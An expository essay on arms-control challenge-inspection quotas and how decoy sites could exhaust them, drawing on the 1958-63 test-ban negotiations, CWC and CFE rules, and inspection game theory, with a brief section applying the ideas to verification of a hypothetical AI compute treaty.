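# Designing challenge-inspection quotas and cost rules to resist deliberate exhaustion

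## What is an inspection quota, and how could decoys use it up?

An inspection quota is the maximum number of inspections that a treaty allows in a set period, usually a year. Arms control treaties limit the weapons a state may own or build, and the parties need to check that the others comply. They do part of this remotely, using their own satellites, sensors and other tools, which diplomats call national technical means. For the rest, they send inspectors to visit bases or factories and report what they find. Governments dislike having foreign inspectors on their bases, so many treaties cap the number of visits. The United States and the Soviet Union were already arguing over the right number in 1963.

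Suppose a state may make three visits a year to a rival's territory. Its satellites find nine places where the rival might be hiding banned missiles. Only one holds missiles, but all nine look alike from above. If the state picks three at random, it has a one-in-three chance of including the right one. If six of the eight empty sites weren't there, the state could visit all three remaining sites and would find the missiles. So a violator that puts up six convincing fakes cuts its risk of getting caught that year from a certainty to a third, without hiding the missiles any better.

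Each of those fakes is a decoy, a site or activity made to look like a violation so that inspectors spend effort on it. A false alarm is any suspicion that proves unfounded, whether or not someone staged it. The other two empty sites are innocent false alarms, and one might be a warehouse with an odd roof. An inspection that finds no violation is called a null visit.

### Terms and treaties

In a routine inspection, inspectors visit a declared site, which is a facility that a state has listed under the treaty, to check that the state's declarations are true. A challenge inspection takes place when another state requests it because it suspects a violation, often at an undeclared site. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) calls challenge inspections a "safety net" that complements routine ones. Routine inspections alone would miss a facility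 that a state left off its list.

A passive quota is the number of inspections a state must accept, and an active quota is the number it may carry out. The *Protocol on Inspection* of the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) sets both, and either can be the limiting one. If a country must accept ten visits a year and six rivals each want two, at least one rival will get fewer than it wants, however large the active quotas are. The protocol counts each challenge inspection against both the challenge quota and the quota for declared sites, so a wasted challenge visit also uses up a routine one.

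Most of the practical experience with such rules is old. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, reviewed 128 arms control agreements and found 17 new ones with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Of the treaties most useful for studying quotas and challenge inspections, only the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) still works as intended. It is in force, and its parties opened the 31st session of their conference in The Hague on 23 November 2026, according to Times of Oman's *Oman participates in Conference of States Parties* (2026). New START, which limited the strategic nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026, and in December the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) still reported no negotiations on a successor.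 The CFE Treaty, which limits tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons in Europe, is largely suspended because Russia withdrew in November 2023 and the treaty's NATO members then suspended it without terminating it, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty)* (2025).

### How exhaustion would work

Exhaustion means using up another party's inspections, money or staff so that a real violation goes unvisited. The worry rests on how quotas work and not on a recorded campaign of decoys, so it helps to spell out everything that has to go right for the violator:

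1. The rival notices the decoy.
2. The decoy looks serious enough to visit.
3. The visit counts against a scarce budget.
4. The budget does not refill in time.
5. The real violation lies somewhere else.

If any one of these fails, the decoy wastes nothing that matters. A treaty rule can go after each of them.

A violator can easily get a decoy building noticed, since satellites already pass overhead, but the building looks like a possible violation only if nobody has explained it. A treaty could require states to announce large construction projects in advance. The violator would then have to either leave the decoy off the list, which is itself a breach, or describe it falsely and hope the description still sounds suspicious.

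Making a decoy look like a serious violation takes more work. At Tucker's workshop, 28 experts discussed an invented case in which the United States suspects a chemical plant in a fictional country. A pediatrician passes on a plant worker's remark about "gas warfare agents". In an intercepted phone call, two managers argue over missing feedstock for a defence ministry order. Infrared images show unusual activity at night. To stage all of this, a government would have to fake a human source, a phone call and a heat signature that agree with one another, which is harder than just running night shifts.

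This is why screening, which uses remote evidence or questions to the suspected state to decide which sites deserve a visit, makes decoys more expensive. The CWC already encourages some screening. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, states should first try, whenever possible, to clear up their doubts by exchanging information and consulting. However, they keep the right to request a challenge inspection, so a state in a hurry can skip this step.

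The visit must also use up something the rival has in limited supply. Under the CFE rules, the inspected state may refuse a challenge inspection, but the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* notes that a refused request does not count against the quota. The inspectors may then name another area or a declared site, according to *Section VIII. Challenge Inspection Within Specified Areas*. A state that wants to drain the quota therefore has to let the inspectors in. A treaty could go further and restore the visit to the quota whenever the host turns out to have staged the activity, but someone would have to prove the staging, and a half-built shed with a guard post is weak evidence of it.

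If a state uses its last visit in March and the quota renews in January, the violator has nine months without any risk of a visit. That is plenty of time to move a few missiles, but it is much less useful to someone running a secret weapons plant for a decade. The quota renews every January, and the violator needs new decoys each time because inspectors have already seen through the old ones. Shorter quota periods would reduce the time without risk, and so would a rule that holds a visit or two in reserve until late in the year.

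The distance between a decoy and the real violation also matters. A CFE challenge inspection covers a "specified area" of up to 65 square kilometres, in which no two points may lie more than 16 kilometres apart, so a decoy in the next valley could lead inspectors to the real violation. The more ground each inspection covers, the farther apart the violator has to place its decoys.

A violator may not want to use decoys, since it usually prefers less attention and nine suspicious sites look worse than one. Its rival may decide it has seen enough and leave the treaty without visiting any of them. Using up inspections makes most sense against a government that needs proof from the ground before it can act, for instance because its allies will not act on satellite pictures alone.

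### What can run out

People usually think of the inspection budget as the number of visits a treaty permits, because treaties state that number. Money and staff, or the political willingness to accuse, can also run out while visits remain.

The CWC sets no yearly number of challenge inspections, but a decoy can still do damage if responding to it leaves fewer resources for routine inspections. In the invented case at Tucker's workshop, one challenge inspection takes 30 of the 200 inspectors at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that carries out the convention's inspections. The OPCW has no separate fund for challenge inspections, so it has to cut back the routine visits to chemical plants that it had planned for the year. The team also cannot arrive together, because two airlines fly to the country each day with ten free seats each. Several countries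 had run trial challenge inspections by then, all with teams of roughly ten people, and Tucker warned that a major military or industrial site could need far more.

States may well become unwilling to accuse one another before the visits or the money run out. In the CWC's first five years, no state requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention and Cuba accused the United States. Tucker writes that states considering such a request weigh, among other things, politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and the fear that the accused state will respond with its own challenge. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay with James McKeon, Panda (2026) judges that the main obstacles to robust nuclear verification have been more political than technical.

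A visit that finds nothing makes the next accusation harder, because the accuser has made a grave charge in public without confirming it and may have shown the other side what its satellites can and cannot see. A government with fifteen visits left may still not dare to ask for another. If so, two or three well-made decoys could do more harm than a dozen sloppy ones, and a larger quota would not help. We can only guess how much embarrassment a government can take, and some would ask again the next month.

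### Baiting and harassment

The requesting state can abuse inspections too. It may demand visits without real grounds, to disrupt a rival's bases and factories or to spy on them. Some governments have viewed challenge inspections roughly this way. In a January 2002 speech that Tucker quotes, John Bolton, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, complained that some CWC parties were treating the challenge process as an abuse of political power.

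An inspection prompted by a decoy looks the same from the outside as one requested to harass or because of an honest mistake. In each case, one state requests a visit and the inspectors find nothing. A rule that penalises such visits will therefore penalise a state that fell for a decoy as heavily as one that wanted to snoop.

This makes the rules hard to write. A bigger quota gives a baited state more chances to find the real site, but it also gives a harasser more chances to make trouble. Charging the requesting state for visits that find nothing discourages harassment, but it also makes a state fooled by a decoy pay for the visit. A milder example is the CFE protocol's rule that no state has to accept more than half of its yearly quota from the same inspecting state. The rule shields a country from one hostile neighbour, but it also limits that neighbour's inspections when the neighbour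 has good reason to be suspicious.

Managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, is a partial solution because it makes spying less rewarding without reducing the number of inspections allowed. British officials who ran trial challenge inspections at their own government's sites concluded that no building is too sensitive for some form of access if the hosts prepare carefully. But limits on access also give a real violator places to hide things.

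### What inspectors would visit under an AI agreement

No AI agreement with on-site inspections is in force, so the likely targets of inspection have to be inferred from proposals and draft treaties. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) considers rules on training AI models with thousands of specialised chips. Under such rules, states might have to disclose the locations of their large data centres, and inspectors would check the chips there and any monitoring mechanisms built into them. Chips kept elsewhere would matter too, since a state could assemble them into an undeclared cluster.

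The International Atomic Energy Agency first designed its inspection system around declared nuclear facilities. Baker notes that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Finding an undeclared AI cluster would require challenge inspections, and a state could provoke these with decoys, such as an empty hall with a heavy power line and a row of cooling units. Harassment would also be a concern. Baker expects users of AI chips to fear that inspections would expose their data and software to spies and saboteurs.

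## Why do treaties limit the number of inspections?

Fear of spies also drove the first long dispute over an inspection quota. From 1958 to 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the hard part because a buried explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and seismologists at the time could not always tell the two apart. Each year therefore brought what the negotiators called unidentified events, and inspectors would have to visit some of them. Nearly all were probably earthquakes, which caused false alarms without anyone staging them.

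Each inspection would have been a large operation. Under the American plan of January 1963, attached to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, a team would fly low over the area, search the ground for radioactive debris and drill if necessary. The team could search 700 to 800 square kilometres. The United States had asked for 200 or 500 in 1961, when it expected to have 19 internationally staffed seismic stations on Soviet soil. The search area grew because having fewer stations nearby made it harder to locate the source of a tremor precisely.

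A government that gives up its right to refuse inspections wants to know beforehand how many it will have to accept. In the test-ban talks, the idea of a quota came up as a way around the Soviet Union's insistence on what amounted to a veto over any visit. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a guide to 65 declassified American documents, describes a letter of May 1959 in which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggested agreeing on a fixed number of visits so that the treaty's control commission would not have to vote on each one. Khrushchev gave no figure but thought "no large number would be necessary". Under the American plan of 1963, the host likewise could not object to a visit as long as some remained in the quota.

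### From a hundred visits to seven

In June 1959 American officials discussed a budget of 100 inspections a year, which was supposed to give a "high probability" of catching any violation. John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought 100 was not quite enough. By May 1960 officials had settled on inspecting 20 percent of the unidentified events above seismic magnitude 4.75, roughly the strength of a 20-kiloton explosion. That came to about 20 inspections a year. The positions then changed as follows, according to Burr and Montford and to TIME's *World test ban chronology* (1963).

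| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | about 20 a year | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | raised only briefly | none |

In a letter of December 1962, Khrushchev again offered two or three inspections. He believed that Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had offered two to four in a private talk that autumn. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, of which only two had to be in areas without earthquakes. The two men may have been remembering different parts of what Dean said.

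In January 1963 William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued for eight to ten inspections, although President Kennedy had privately allowed him to settle for five. The Soviet delegates refused to discuss more than three. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one".

Foster objected to a quota of three inspections a year on practical grounds. The United States would have to save one until almost the end of the year, because the Soviet Union could test freely once the quota was used up. That would leave two for the other months. Saving one inspection sets aside a third of a quota of three, compared with a tenth of a quota of ten.

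### Did the numbers follow the seismology?

In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements, Daley (2026) views both the three and the seven as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should tolerate, rather than numbers that came from technical experts.

The Soviet figure for inspections was plainly political. It stayed at two or three from 1960 onwards, except for about a year at zero, while estimates of unidentified events changed a great deal. In August 1962 the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, met Dean in a Geneva hotel room and called on-site inspection "entirely political", according to the State Department's *Disto 727 from Geneva, August 16*. Kuznetsov seemed to accept that some events would go unidentified every year. But when the Americans offered to send scientists to Moscow to explain random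 sampling, he declined because their explanation could have no bearing on a political decision.

The American number was originally based on data, but the data were wrong. After a series of American underground tests in 1958, the Air Force concluded that far more Soviet earthquakes resembled small nuclear explosions than anyone had thought. In July 1959 the White House science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, used these figures to tell President Eisenhower that unless the United States inspected about 1,715 events a year, it had a negligible chance of identifying even one of a series of tests below five kilotons. Burr and Montford report that the Air Force's earthquake estimates were "too high by a significant factor". The Soviets had challenged the estimates at the time, but the work was so secret that the Americans took years to find the mistake.

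In the summer of 1962, results from Project Vela, a Pentagon research programme on detecting tests, lowered the estimates, and after some hesitation the United States reduced the number of inspections it demanded. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode records that in July the official position was still that the new results had not led to any decision to reduce the number. On 1 August Kennedy told a White House meeting that the secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, now thought six inspections would be enough instead of 12 to 20, but that this was not the government's position. On the tape, which Naftali (2001) edited for *The Presidential Recordings*, Foster also reports that at breakfast with four senators that morning, Richard Russell had conceded that the science probably justified some reduction. Russell's view mattered as much as Vela's findings because the administration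 needed the Senate's consent to any treaty.

Better seismology reduced the number of inspections the United States demanded, but some arithmetic suggests it didn't determine the final number. In 1960, the demand for 20 visits, meant to cover 20 percent of unidentified events, implied about 100 such events a year. Late in 1962 Wiesner, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, put the figure at 75 a year above magnitude 4.0, and at perhaps 20 if the treaty added 100 unmanned stations. His count used a lower magnitude threshold than the 1960 figure and so included smaller tremors, which means the real improvement was bigger than a drop from 100 to 75. The old 20 percent rule would have given 15 visits without the stations and four with them. The United States asked for eight to ten, then seven, and was ready to accept five.

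If one of those 75 events had been a secret test and the Americans had picked their visits at random, seven visits would have had about a one in eleven chance of finding it, and three visits a one in 25 chance. Intelligence would have improved both odds, but no seismologist could say that seven visits were enough and three were too few.

Foster more or less conceded this. When the Soviet delegate Nikolai Fedorenko asked for specific figures linking the number of stations to the number of visits, Foster doubted that an exact relationship existed and said that "political judgments" were involved. Fedorenko replied that the Americans had already halved their demand, which he said proved that the old one had no foundation. That was a little unfair, since the evidence had changed. So Daley is right about the level of the American number, but it would not have fallen as far or as soon without Vela.

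### Why a host wants a cap

Soviet leaders talked mostly about espionage. Khrushchev told the British ambassador that American and British scientists were part of a scheme to "introduce spies into the USSR", and later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. He had some grounds for suspicion, since Eisenhower had wanted inspections partly to put "qualified observers" inside a closed country, and other senior Americans had spoken openly of the intelligence benefits.

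Finkelstein (1962), in *Arms inspection*, explains that the Soviet Union valued secrecy more than the West did because its military strength and system of government depended on it far more. Finkelstein was not sure that the United States would find inspection easy either, because visits might expose industrial and commercial secrets. On this view, every visit risks exposing the host's secrets, even a visit to the site of a natural earthquake, and a cap limits the total risk.

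Besides capping the number of inspections, a treaty can limit how much each one reveals. The Americans offered safeguards on the inspectors' route to the site, observers from the host country and special arrangements for sensitive areas, an early form of managed access. If such measures work, the host can accept more inspections. But the Soviet negotiators hardly engaged with these offers.

Disruption is a simpler reason to limit inspections. An aircraft and a drilling crew working across 700 square kilometres are a nuisance for any local commander, and 20 such visits a year are much more disruptive than three. Semyon Tsarapkin, another of the Soviet delegates, said flatly that his country would not let inspectors in eight to ten times a year.

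A cap also limits harassment, although the American plan had another defence against it. An official of the control system would first have to certify, using agreed criteria, that an event had been located but not identified. This would prevent a government from inventing a tremor, but the government could still choose the events closest to a missile base from a list of 75 certified ones. A cap would at least limit this to a few cases a year.

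The last reason is equal treatment. In 1959 a panel under the physicist Robert Bacher considered whether inspectors should visit a percentage of seismic events or a set number. A percentage sends more inspectors to whichever country has more earthquakes, whether or not it is cheating, while a set number can be the same for every country. An equal quota would still have felt unfair, since the more secretive country loses more with each visit.

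### The case against a cap

John McCloy, who had been Kennedy's adviser on disarmament, put the opposing view at the White House meeting of 1 August. If an event looked suspicious, McCloy said, "I've got to come down and test this event." Under a cap, the inspecting side cannot do this once it has used its last visit, however good the evidence. Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, a study of how inspectors might police a ban on weapons production and testing, had already called the ability to follow up suspicious evidence an essential condition for any method of inspection. Without a cap, a violator also could not exhaust the other side's visits, although it could still exhaust the other side's money or staff.

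The usual reason was that inspections only had to make cheating risky, not catch every violation. In March 1959 Christian Herter, then acting secretary of state, told colleagues that Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence". McCone thought this was a new idea, but two other officials replied that it had been part of the government's thinking since the talks began. Khrushchev similarly expected the mere possibility of a visit to have a "sobering effect". A violator cannot know which of the 75 events its rival is unable to explain will get one of the seven visits.

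This answer is convincing only while some visits remain. In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev about an idea from the neutral countries at the Geneva talks to set one quota for several years, with more freedom over when to use it. Their letter, included in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), gives no figure. Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from later that month, put the rumoured total at 30, or slightly more than four a year.

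If a quota covers a longer period, a state that uses up its visits early has to wait years for new ones. Wiesner suggested to Kennedy that year that a multi-year quota could carry a yearly limit, for instance three visits in any one year from a total of ten. This would protect the host from a sudden rush of inspectors and stop the inspecting side from using up all its visits early, perhaps on false alarms.

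### Hidden tests and staged ones

Officials in these years thought hard about cheating, but mainly about how a state might hide a real test. Albert Latter, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that an explosion inside a large cavity would shake the surrounding rock far less, an effect known as decoupling. Kistiakowsky described to Eisenhower a 100-kiloton test muffled by a factor of 200, which would produce the signal of a half-kiloton blast and disappear among the many small earthquakes. But even a 10-kiloton test would need a hole of about a million cubic metres, costing two to four million dollars. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) recounts that American scientists tested the theory with a series of chemical explosions between December 1959 and March 1960. In April 1963 some officials also worried that a state might pass off a weapons test as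 a peaceful explosion for a public works project.

All of these tricks make a real violation look innocent. The evasion schemes that Burr and Montford describe do not include a decoy, which would make innocent activity look like a violation.

Melman's study set up three "evasion teams", whose reports deal with secret production, preparations made before inspection begins, and evasion by a second-rank power. Melman was optimistic overall, because anyone building complex weapons in secret would have to escape notice at many points, from the machine tools to the final assembly, while inspectors needed to watch only a few. But he assumed that inspectors could pursue a suspicion when they found one. An inspectorate with three visits a year might have to leave most suspicions uninvestigated.

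The Soviet Union also had little reason to stage fake tests, because natural events already caused so many false alarms. Suppose it had added ten convincing decoys to the 75 events. The chance that seven random visits would include one real test would have fallen from about 9 percent to about 8. Decoys made a much bigger difference in the earlier missile example, where only two sites were innocent to begin with. A violator gains most from decoys where innocent false alarms are rare. The RAND mathematician Melvin Dresher modelled the underlying problem of a violator facing an inspector who can make only a few visits.

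### A treaty without underground tests

The dispute ended on 15 July 1963, when Khrushchev met the American and British negotiators in Moscow and withdrew his offer of even two or three inspections. He compared their proposed safeguards against spying to a cat's promise to leave the bacon alone. On 5 August the three governments signed a treaty that bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that would have required inspections. Both sides kept testing underground, and Jacobson and Stein report that in the first years after the treaty the United States did so almost ten times as often as the Soviet Union.

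The difference of four visits a year was probably not what prevented a complete test ban. Kennedy would have accepted five, and Burr and Montford believe that other problems would have prevented an agreement even if the two sides had met in the middle. The two sides had not settled who would serve on the teams or how large an area each visit would cover. The Soviet side wanted to fix the number first and expected the rest to follow easily, while the Western side would not commit to a number until it knew what a visit would consist of. Foster thought it futile to agree on a quota that other rules could then block. Jacobson and Stein add that American policy was never flexible enough to reveal what the Soviet Union would have accepted. When diplomats wrote a ban on all tests in the 1990s, they set no yearly number and made each inspection depend on a vote.

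## How quickly do decoys weaken a fixed quota?

When all the suspicious sites look alike, the inspecting state can do no better than choose which ones to visit at random. If one of N sites contains the violation and the state can visit m of them, its chance of finding the violation is m/N. New START allowed 18 visits a year. With that quota, the state is certain to find the violation among 18 suspicious sites, but its chance falls to 50 percent with 36 sites and 10 percent with 180.

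The first decoys reduce the chance of detection the most. Adding 18 decoys to 18 sites cuts it by 50 percentage points. The next 18 decoys cut it by 17 points, and the 18 after that by 8. To lower it from 50 percent to 10 percent, the violator needs 144 decoys beyond the first 18.

A violator with several real sites needs far more decoys, because the inspectors only have to find one. If r of the N sites are real, the chance of finding at least one is

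1 − C(N − r, m) / C(N, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that every visit goes to a site with nothing in it. With 18 visits and 180 sites, the inspectors have a 10 percent chance of success if one site is real, 19 percent if two are, and 66 percent if ten are. A violator with ten real sites would need a list of about 1,700 to bring its risk down to 10 percent. Decoys are much cheaper for someone hiding one thing.

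### When suspicions arrive one at a time

Drawing sites from a hat works for buildings, which stay where they are. Under a test ban, tremors would have come one after another, and the inspecting state would have had to decide each time whether to use one of its visits, without knowing what tremors would follow that year. Dresher (1962) studied this problem as a game in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. The memorandum covers seismic events under a test ban and items from an assembly line under a limit on weapons production. It also addresses the concern that a state might tamper with the pool from which the inspectors draw. Adding decoys is one way to tamper with it.

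In the basic game there are n suspicious events and m visits. At each event, the violator decides whether to cheat and the inspecting state simultaneously decides whether to visit. The violator cheats at most once. A visit always exposes a violation at that event. The violator sees every visit, so it knows how many are left. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, report Dresher's payoffs for the inspecting state as +1 for a violation it catches, −1 for one it misses, and 0 if the other side obeys the treaty throughout. The violator's payoffs have the opposite signs.

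The smallest interesting case has two events and one visit. If the inspecting state always visits the same event, the violator cheats at the other. So it should randomize, visiting the first event with some probability p. A violator that cheats at once then gives the inspecting state an average of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. A violator that waits will cheat safely if the visit has been used and behave if it hasn't, for an average of −p. The inspecting state does best when the two averages are equal, at p = 1/3, which gives it an average result of −1/3.

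Longer games build on shorter ones, since after each event the two sides face the same problem with one event fewer. The inspecting state's average result when both sides play as well as they can, which game theorists call the value, is

−C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

For ten events and three visits, the numerator is C(9, 3) = 84 and the denominator is 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176, so the value is −84/176, or about −0.48. A value of 0 would mean the quota gives complete protection, and −1 would mean it gives none.

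| Suspicious events (n) | Visits (m) | Share visited | Value to the inspecting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 30% | −0.48 |
| 20 | 3 | 15% | −0.72 |
| 40 | 3 | 7.5% | −0.85 |
| 20 | 6 | 30% | −0.45 |
| 40 | 6 | 15% | −0.71 |
| 40 | 12 | 30% | −0.43 |

With a quota fixed at three visits, each doubling of the list roughly halves the remaining protection. A quota that grows in proportion to the list keeps its value and even gains slightly. On long lists the value is close to −(1 − 2m/n), so it depends almost entirely on the share of events that inspectors visit.

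The same formula can be applied to the 1963 dispute, in which the United States wanted seven visits and the Soviet Union offered three. With about 75 unidentified events a year, seven visits score −0.82 and three score −0.92. On this scoring, the four-visit difference was worth about a tenth of a secret test.

### Announcing the odds

Dresher's +1 for catching a violation is a little odd, because a government that catches its rival cheating has avoided something worse, but its treaty has still failed and it would rather the rival had behaved. Once the payoffs reflect this, if the inspecting state were sure that the other side would behave, it would save its visits, and the other side could then cheat. The ordinary solution therefore always includes some cheating.

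Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, found a solution in which the inspecting state announces in advance how it will choose its visits. The other side can't do the same, because it has already promised to obey and can hardly announce that it won't. At each event, the inspecting state draws lots to decide whether to visit, at published odds that leave the violator nothing to gain on average by cheating. The violator then obeys while at least one visit remains and cheats once none are left.

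Commitment can greatly reduce the inspecting state's average loss. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives formulas for the loss with and without commitment. If there are ten events and three visits, and a caught violation harms the inspecting state half as much as a missed one, the average loss is 0.84 without commitment and 0.48 with it.

The second figure is the same as in Dresher's game. Here it is the chance that the lots use up all three visits before the last event, which is 72 percent with 20 events and 85 percent with 40. At the published odds, decoys can exhaust the quota without fooling anyone, because they keep the draw going until the visits are gone.

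Governments would find the commitment hard to keep. The inspecting state must keep sending teams to a country it expects to comply, and must forgo a visit when the draw rules one out, even if satellite images look alarming. John McCloy had instead wanted a visit whenever an event looked suspicious. The other side must also be able to check the odds, so von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel or some other device with a verifiable probability. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, extend the idea to inspectors who may raise false alarms, and find that announcing the procedure still leads to legal conduct under reasonable assumptions.

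### Holding visits back

An inspecting state should visit the next event less often than an even spread of its remaining visits would imply. Dresher worked out the value of the game but not the best odds of a visit, which von Stengel supplies. With three visits left and ten events to come, the state should visit the next event 26 percent of the time, not 30. With one visit left for the same ten events, each of the first nine should have a one in eleven chance of a visit, and the last a two in eleven chance.

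This supports keeping a reserve, but not Foster's plan to save one visit in three until almost the end of the year. A reserve deters only if the inspecting state might use it at any time. If the Soviet Union had known of Foster's plan, it could have tested safely once the other two visits were used. For ten events and three visits, holding the third visit until the last event lowers the value from −0.48 to −0.61.

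Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, connect the case for waiting to the maxim that the threat is more powerful than the execution. They also give an example in which waiting gains nothing. Someone with 20 truckloads of toxic waste can dump one in the river each day for 20 days, and an inspector can watch on only one of those days. If legal disposal costs half as much as getting caught with a load, the inspector should watch on the first day with probability one half. Waiting doesn't help because a dumper who is caught is penalized for only that load and can keep dumping. Holding inspections in reserve helps when one discovery stops the violator, as it does in Dresher's game and more or less would in arms control.

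A heavier penalty lets the inspecting state hold back more of its visits. In von Stengel's general solution, b is the violator's loss if caught, relative to its gain if it succeeds, and the denominator becomes the sum of C(n, i) × b^(m − i), for i from 0 to m. Dresher's game has b = 1. With b = 0, where a caught violator merely has to stop, the value is −(1 − m/n), the same as drawing the visits from a hat. For 40 events and three visits, raising b from 1 to 10 cuts the average loss from 0.85 to 0.40, while doubling the quota instead cuts it only to 0.71. It is far from clear that any treaty could guarantee a penalty ten times the violator's potential gain, but such a penalty would do more against decoys than a few extra visits.

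### Hiding the count

Avenhaus and Krieger prove that, for any number of events and visits, a violator does better if it can count the remaining visits. The size of the advantage varies widely. With ten events and five visits, a violator that must plan without seeing any visits gains nothing on average by cheating, whereas one that can count gains 0.20. With three visits, hiding the visits from the violator improves the inspecting state's result from −0.48 to −0.40 if there are ten events, but by less than 0.01 if there are 40.

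So secrecy helps least where decoys are most numerous. It is also hard to maintain, because the host country notices when inspectors arrive. A treaty could instead hide the size of the quota, for example by asking a neutral body to draw it by lot each year, but a host that wants to know how many visits it must accept would probably refuse.

### Refilling the quota

With yearly quotas, the violator gets another chance each year that its rival will run out of visits before the year ends. Suppose there are ten events and three visits in each of two years. If unused visits lapse at the end of each year, the value over both years is −0.60. If the treaty instead grants six visits for the whole two years, the value is −0.45. This is an argument for the multi-year quota that Kennedy and Macmillan described to Khrushchev in 1963.

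All these figures are based on a violation that is a single event, like a nuclear test. But a secret factory takes months to build and has to stay hidden throughout. Against a factory, the inspecting state should worry most about the longest period when it has no visits left, and a multi-year quota can lengthen that period.

The simplest rolling quota, which forbids more than three visits in any twelve months, does nothing against decoys, although rolling periods are the usual remedy. Every schedule that obeys this rule also obeys a limit of three per calendar year, so the rule can only remove options that a yearly reset would allow the inspecting state. A state that has used all three visits by the end of March must wait until the following March for a full quota, whereas a yearly reset would restore it in January. The rolling rule does spare the host six visits in quick succession around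 New Year, which the host may value.

A treaty against slow violations should credit visits one at a time, say one every four months, and let unused ones accumulate. The inspecting state is then never without a visit for more than four months, however many decoys go up, and that is too short a time to build a plant that takes a year. A treaty against quick violations should make all the visits available at the start. With twelve events spread evenly over the year, the value is −0.55 if all three visits are available in January, −0.71 if they arrive one by one and accumulate, and −0.82 if they arrive one by one and lapse when the next is due.

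Von Stengel mentions a more radical option: replace the fixed number in the treaty with an overall frequency of inspection, and use a public randomising device to choose which events to inspect. The inspections then never run out. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of a visit reaches 1/(1 + b), where b is the penalty. If b is 1, the inspectors must visit half of all suspicious events, which no host would accept. If b is 10, they must visit one in eleven, or fewer than four a year for 40 events. A fixed quota of four visits with the same penalty would still leave an average loss of 0.26.

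Under a frequency rule, a decoy also brings more inspectors to the country that built it. A host with 40 suspicious events could expect about four visits, or about 40 if it added 400 decoys. But the host gives up its cap on visits, and the inspecting side could still run out of money or staff. The CFE Treaty also uses percentages, but of declared forces rather than suspicious events.

### Inspectors who make mistakes

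In Dresher's model, inspectors always recognise a violation when they reach it. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) observe in *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament* that the test-ban studies of 1961 to 1968 concentrated on game theory and gave less attention to measurement errors. Later models account for these errors.

In Avenhaus and Krieger's model, each visit has a fixed probability of missing a real violation. If the violator loses as much when caught as it gains when it succeeds, a one-in-four chance of missing lowers the value for ten events and three visits from −0.48 to −0.58. For 40 events and three visits, the value falls only from −0.85 to −0.89, because the inspectors were already unlikely to visit the right place.

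If inspectors miss more than half of the violations at the events they visit, no quota is large enough to deter cheating, even without decoys. The violator will always cheat, because it has better than even odds of escaping detection even when an inspection is certain. A heavier penalty raises this threshold, which reaches ten violations in eleven at b = 10. Hosts could therefore defeat a generous quota more cheaply by negotiating managed access so tight that inspectors usually see nothing than by building decoys.

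Inspectors can also report a violation where there is none. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) examines a plant that may be polluting a river and an inspector who can test the water once, at a secret time. The plant gains in proportion to how long it pollutes undetected, and it doesn't notice the test unless the inspector raises an alarm. After a false alarm, it starts polluting at once because the inspector has used the only test. With a perfect test, the plant pollutes undetected for an average of 37 percent of the period. If the test gives false alarms 20 percent of the time, this rises to 39 percent. If it instead misses 20 percent of violations, the figure is 45 percent.

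So in this model, missed violations do more harm than false alarms. But the model's false alarms occur at random, whereas a state that stages them chooses when they occur and learns for certain that an inspection has been used. The model also allows only one inspection. Avenhaus and Krieger solve the case with both kinds of error for any number of events, but again with only one inspection. They find that with two inspections and three events the problem already splits into several cases, and they judge a general solution infeasible.

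### What if decoys cost something?

The table assumes that the violator can add events for free. In practice each decoy has a cost, and later decoys achieve less, so at some point the violator will stop adding them. With ten innocent events and three visits, if each decoy costs 1 percent of what the violation is worth to the violator, it does best to stage 13, which takes the value from −0.48 to −0.75. At 4 percent, even the first decoy costs slightly more than it brings in.

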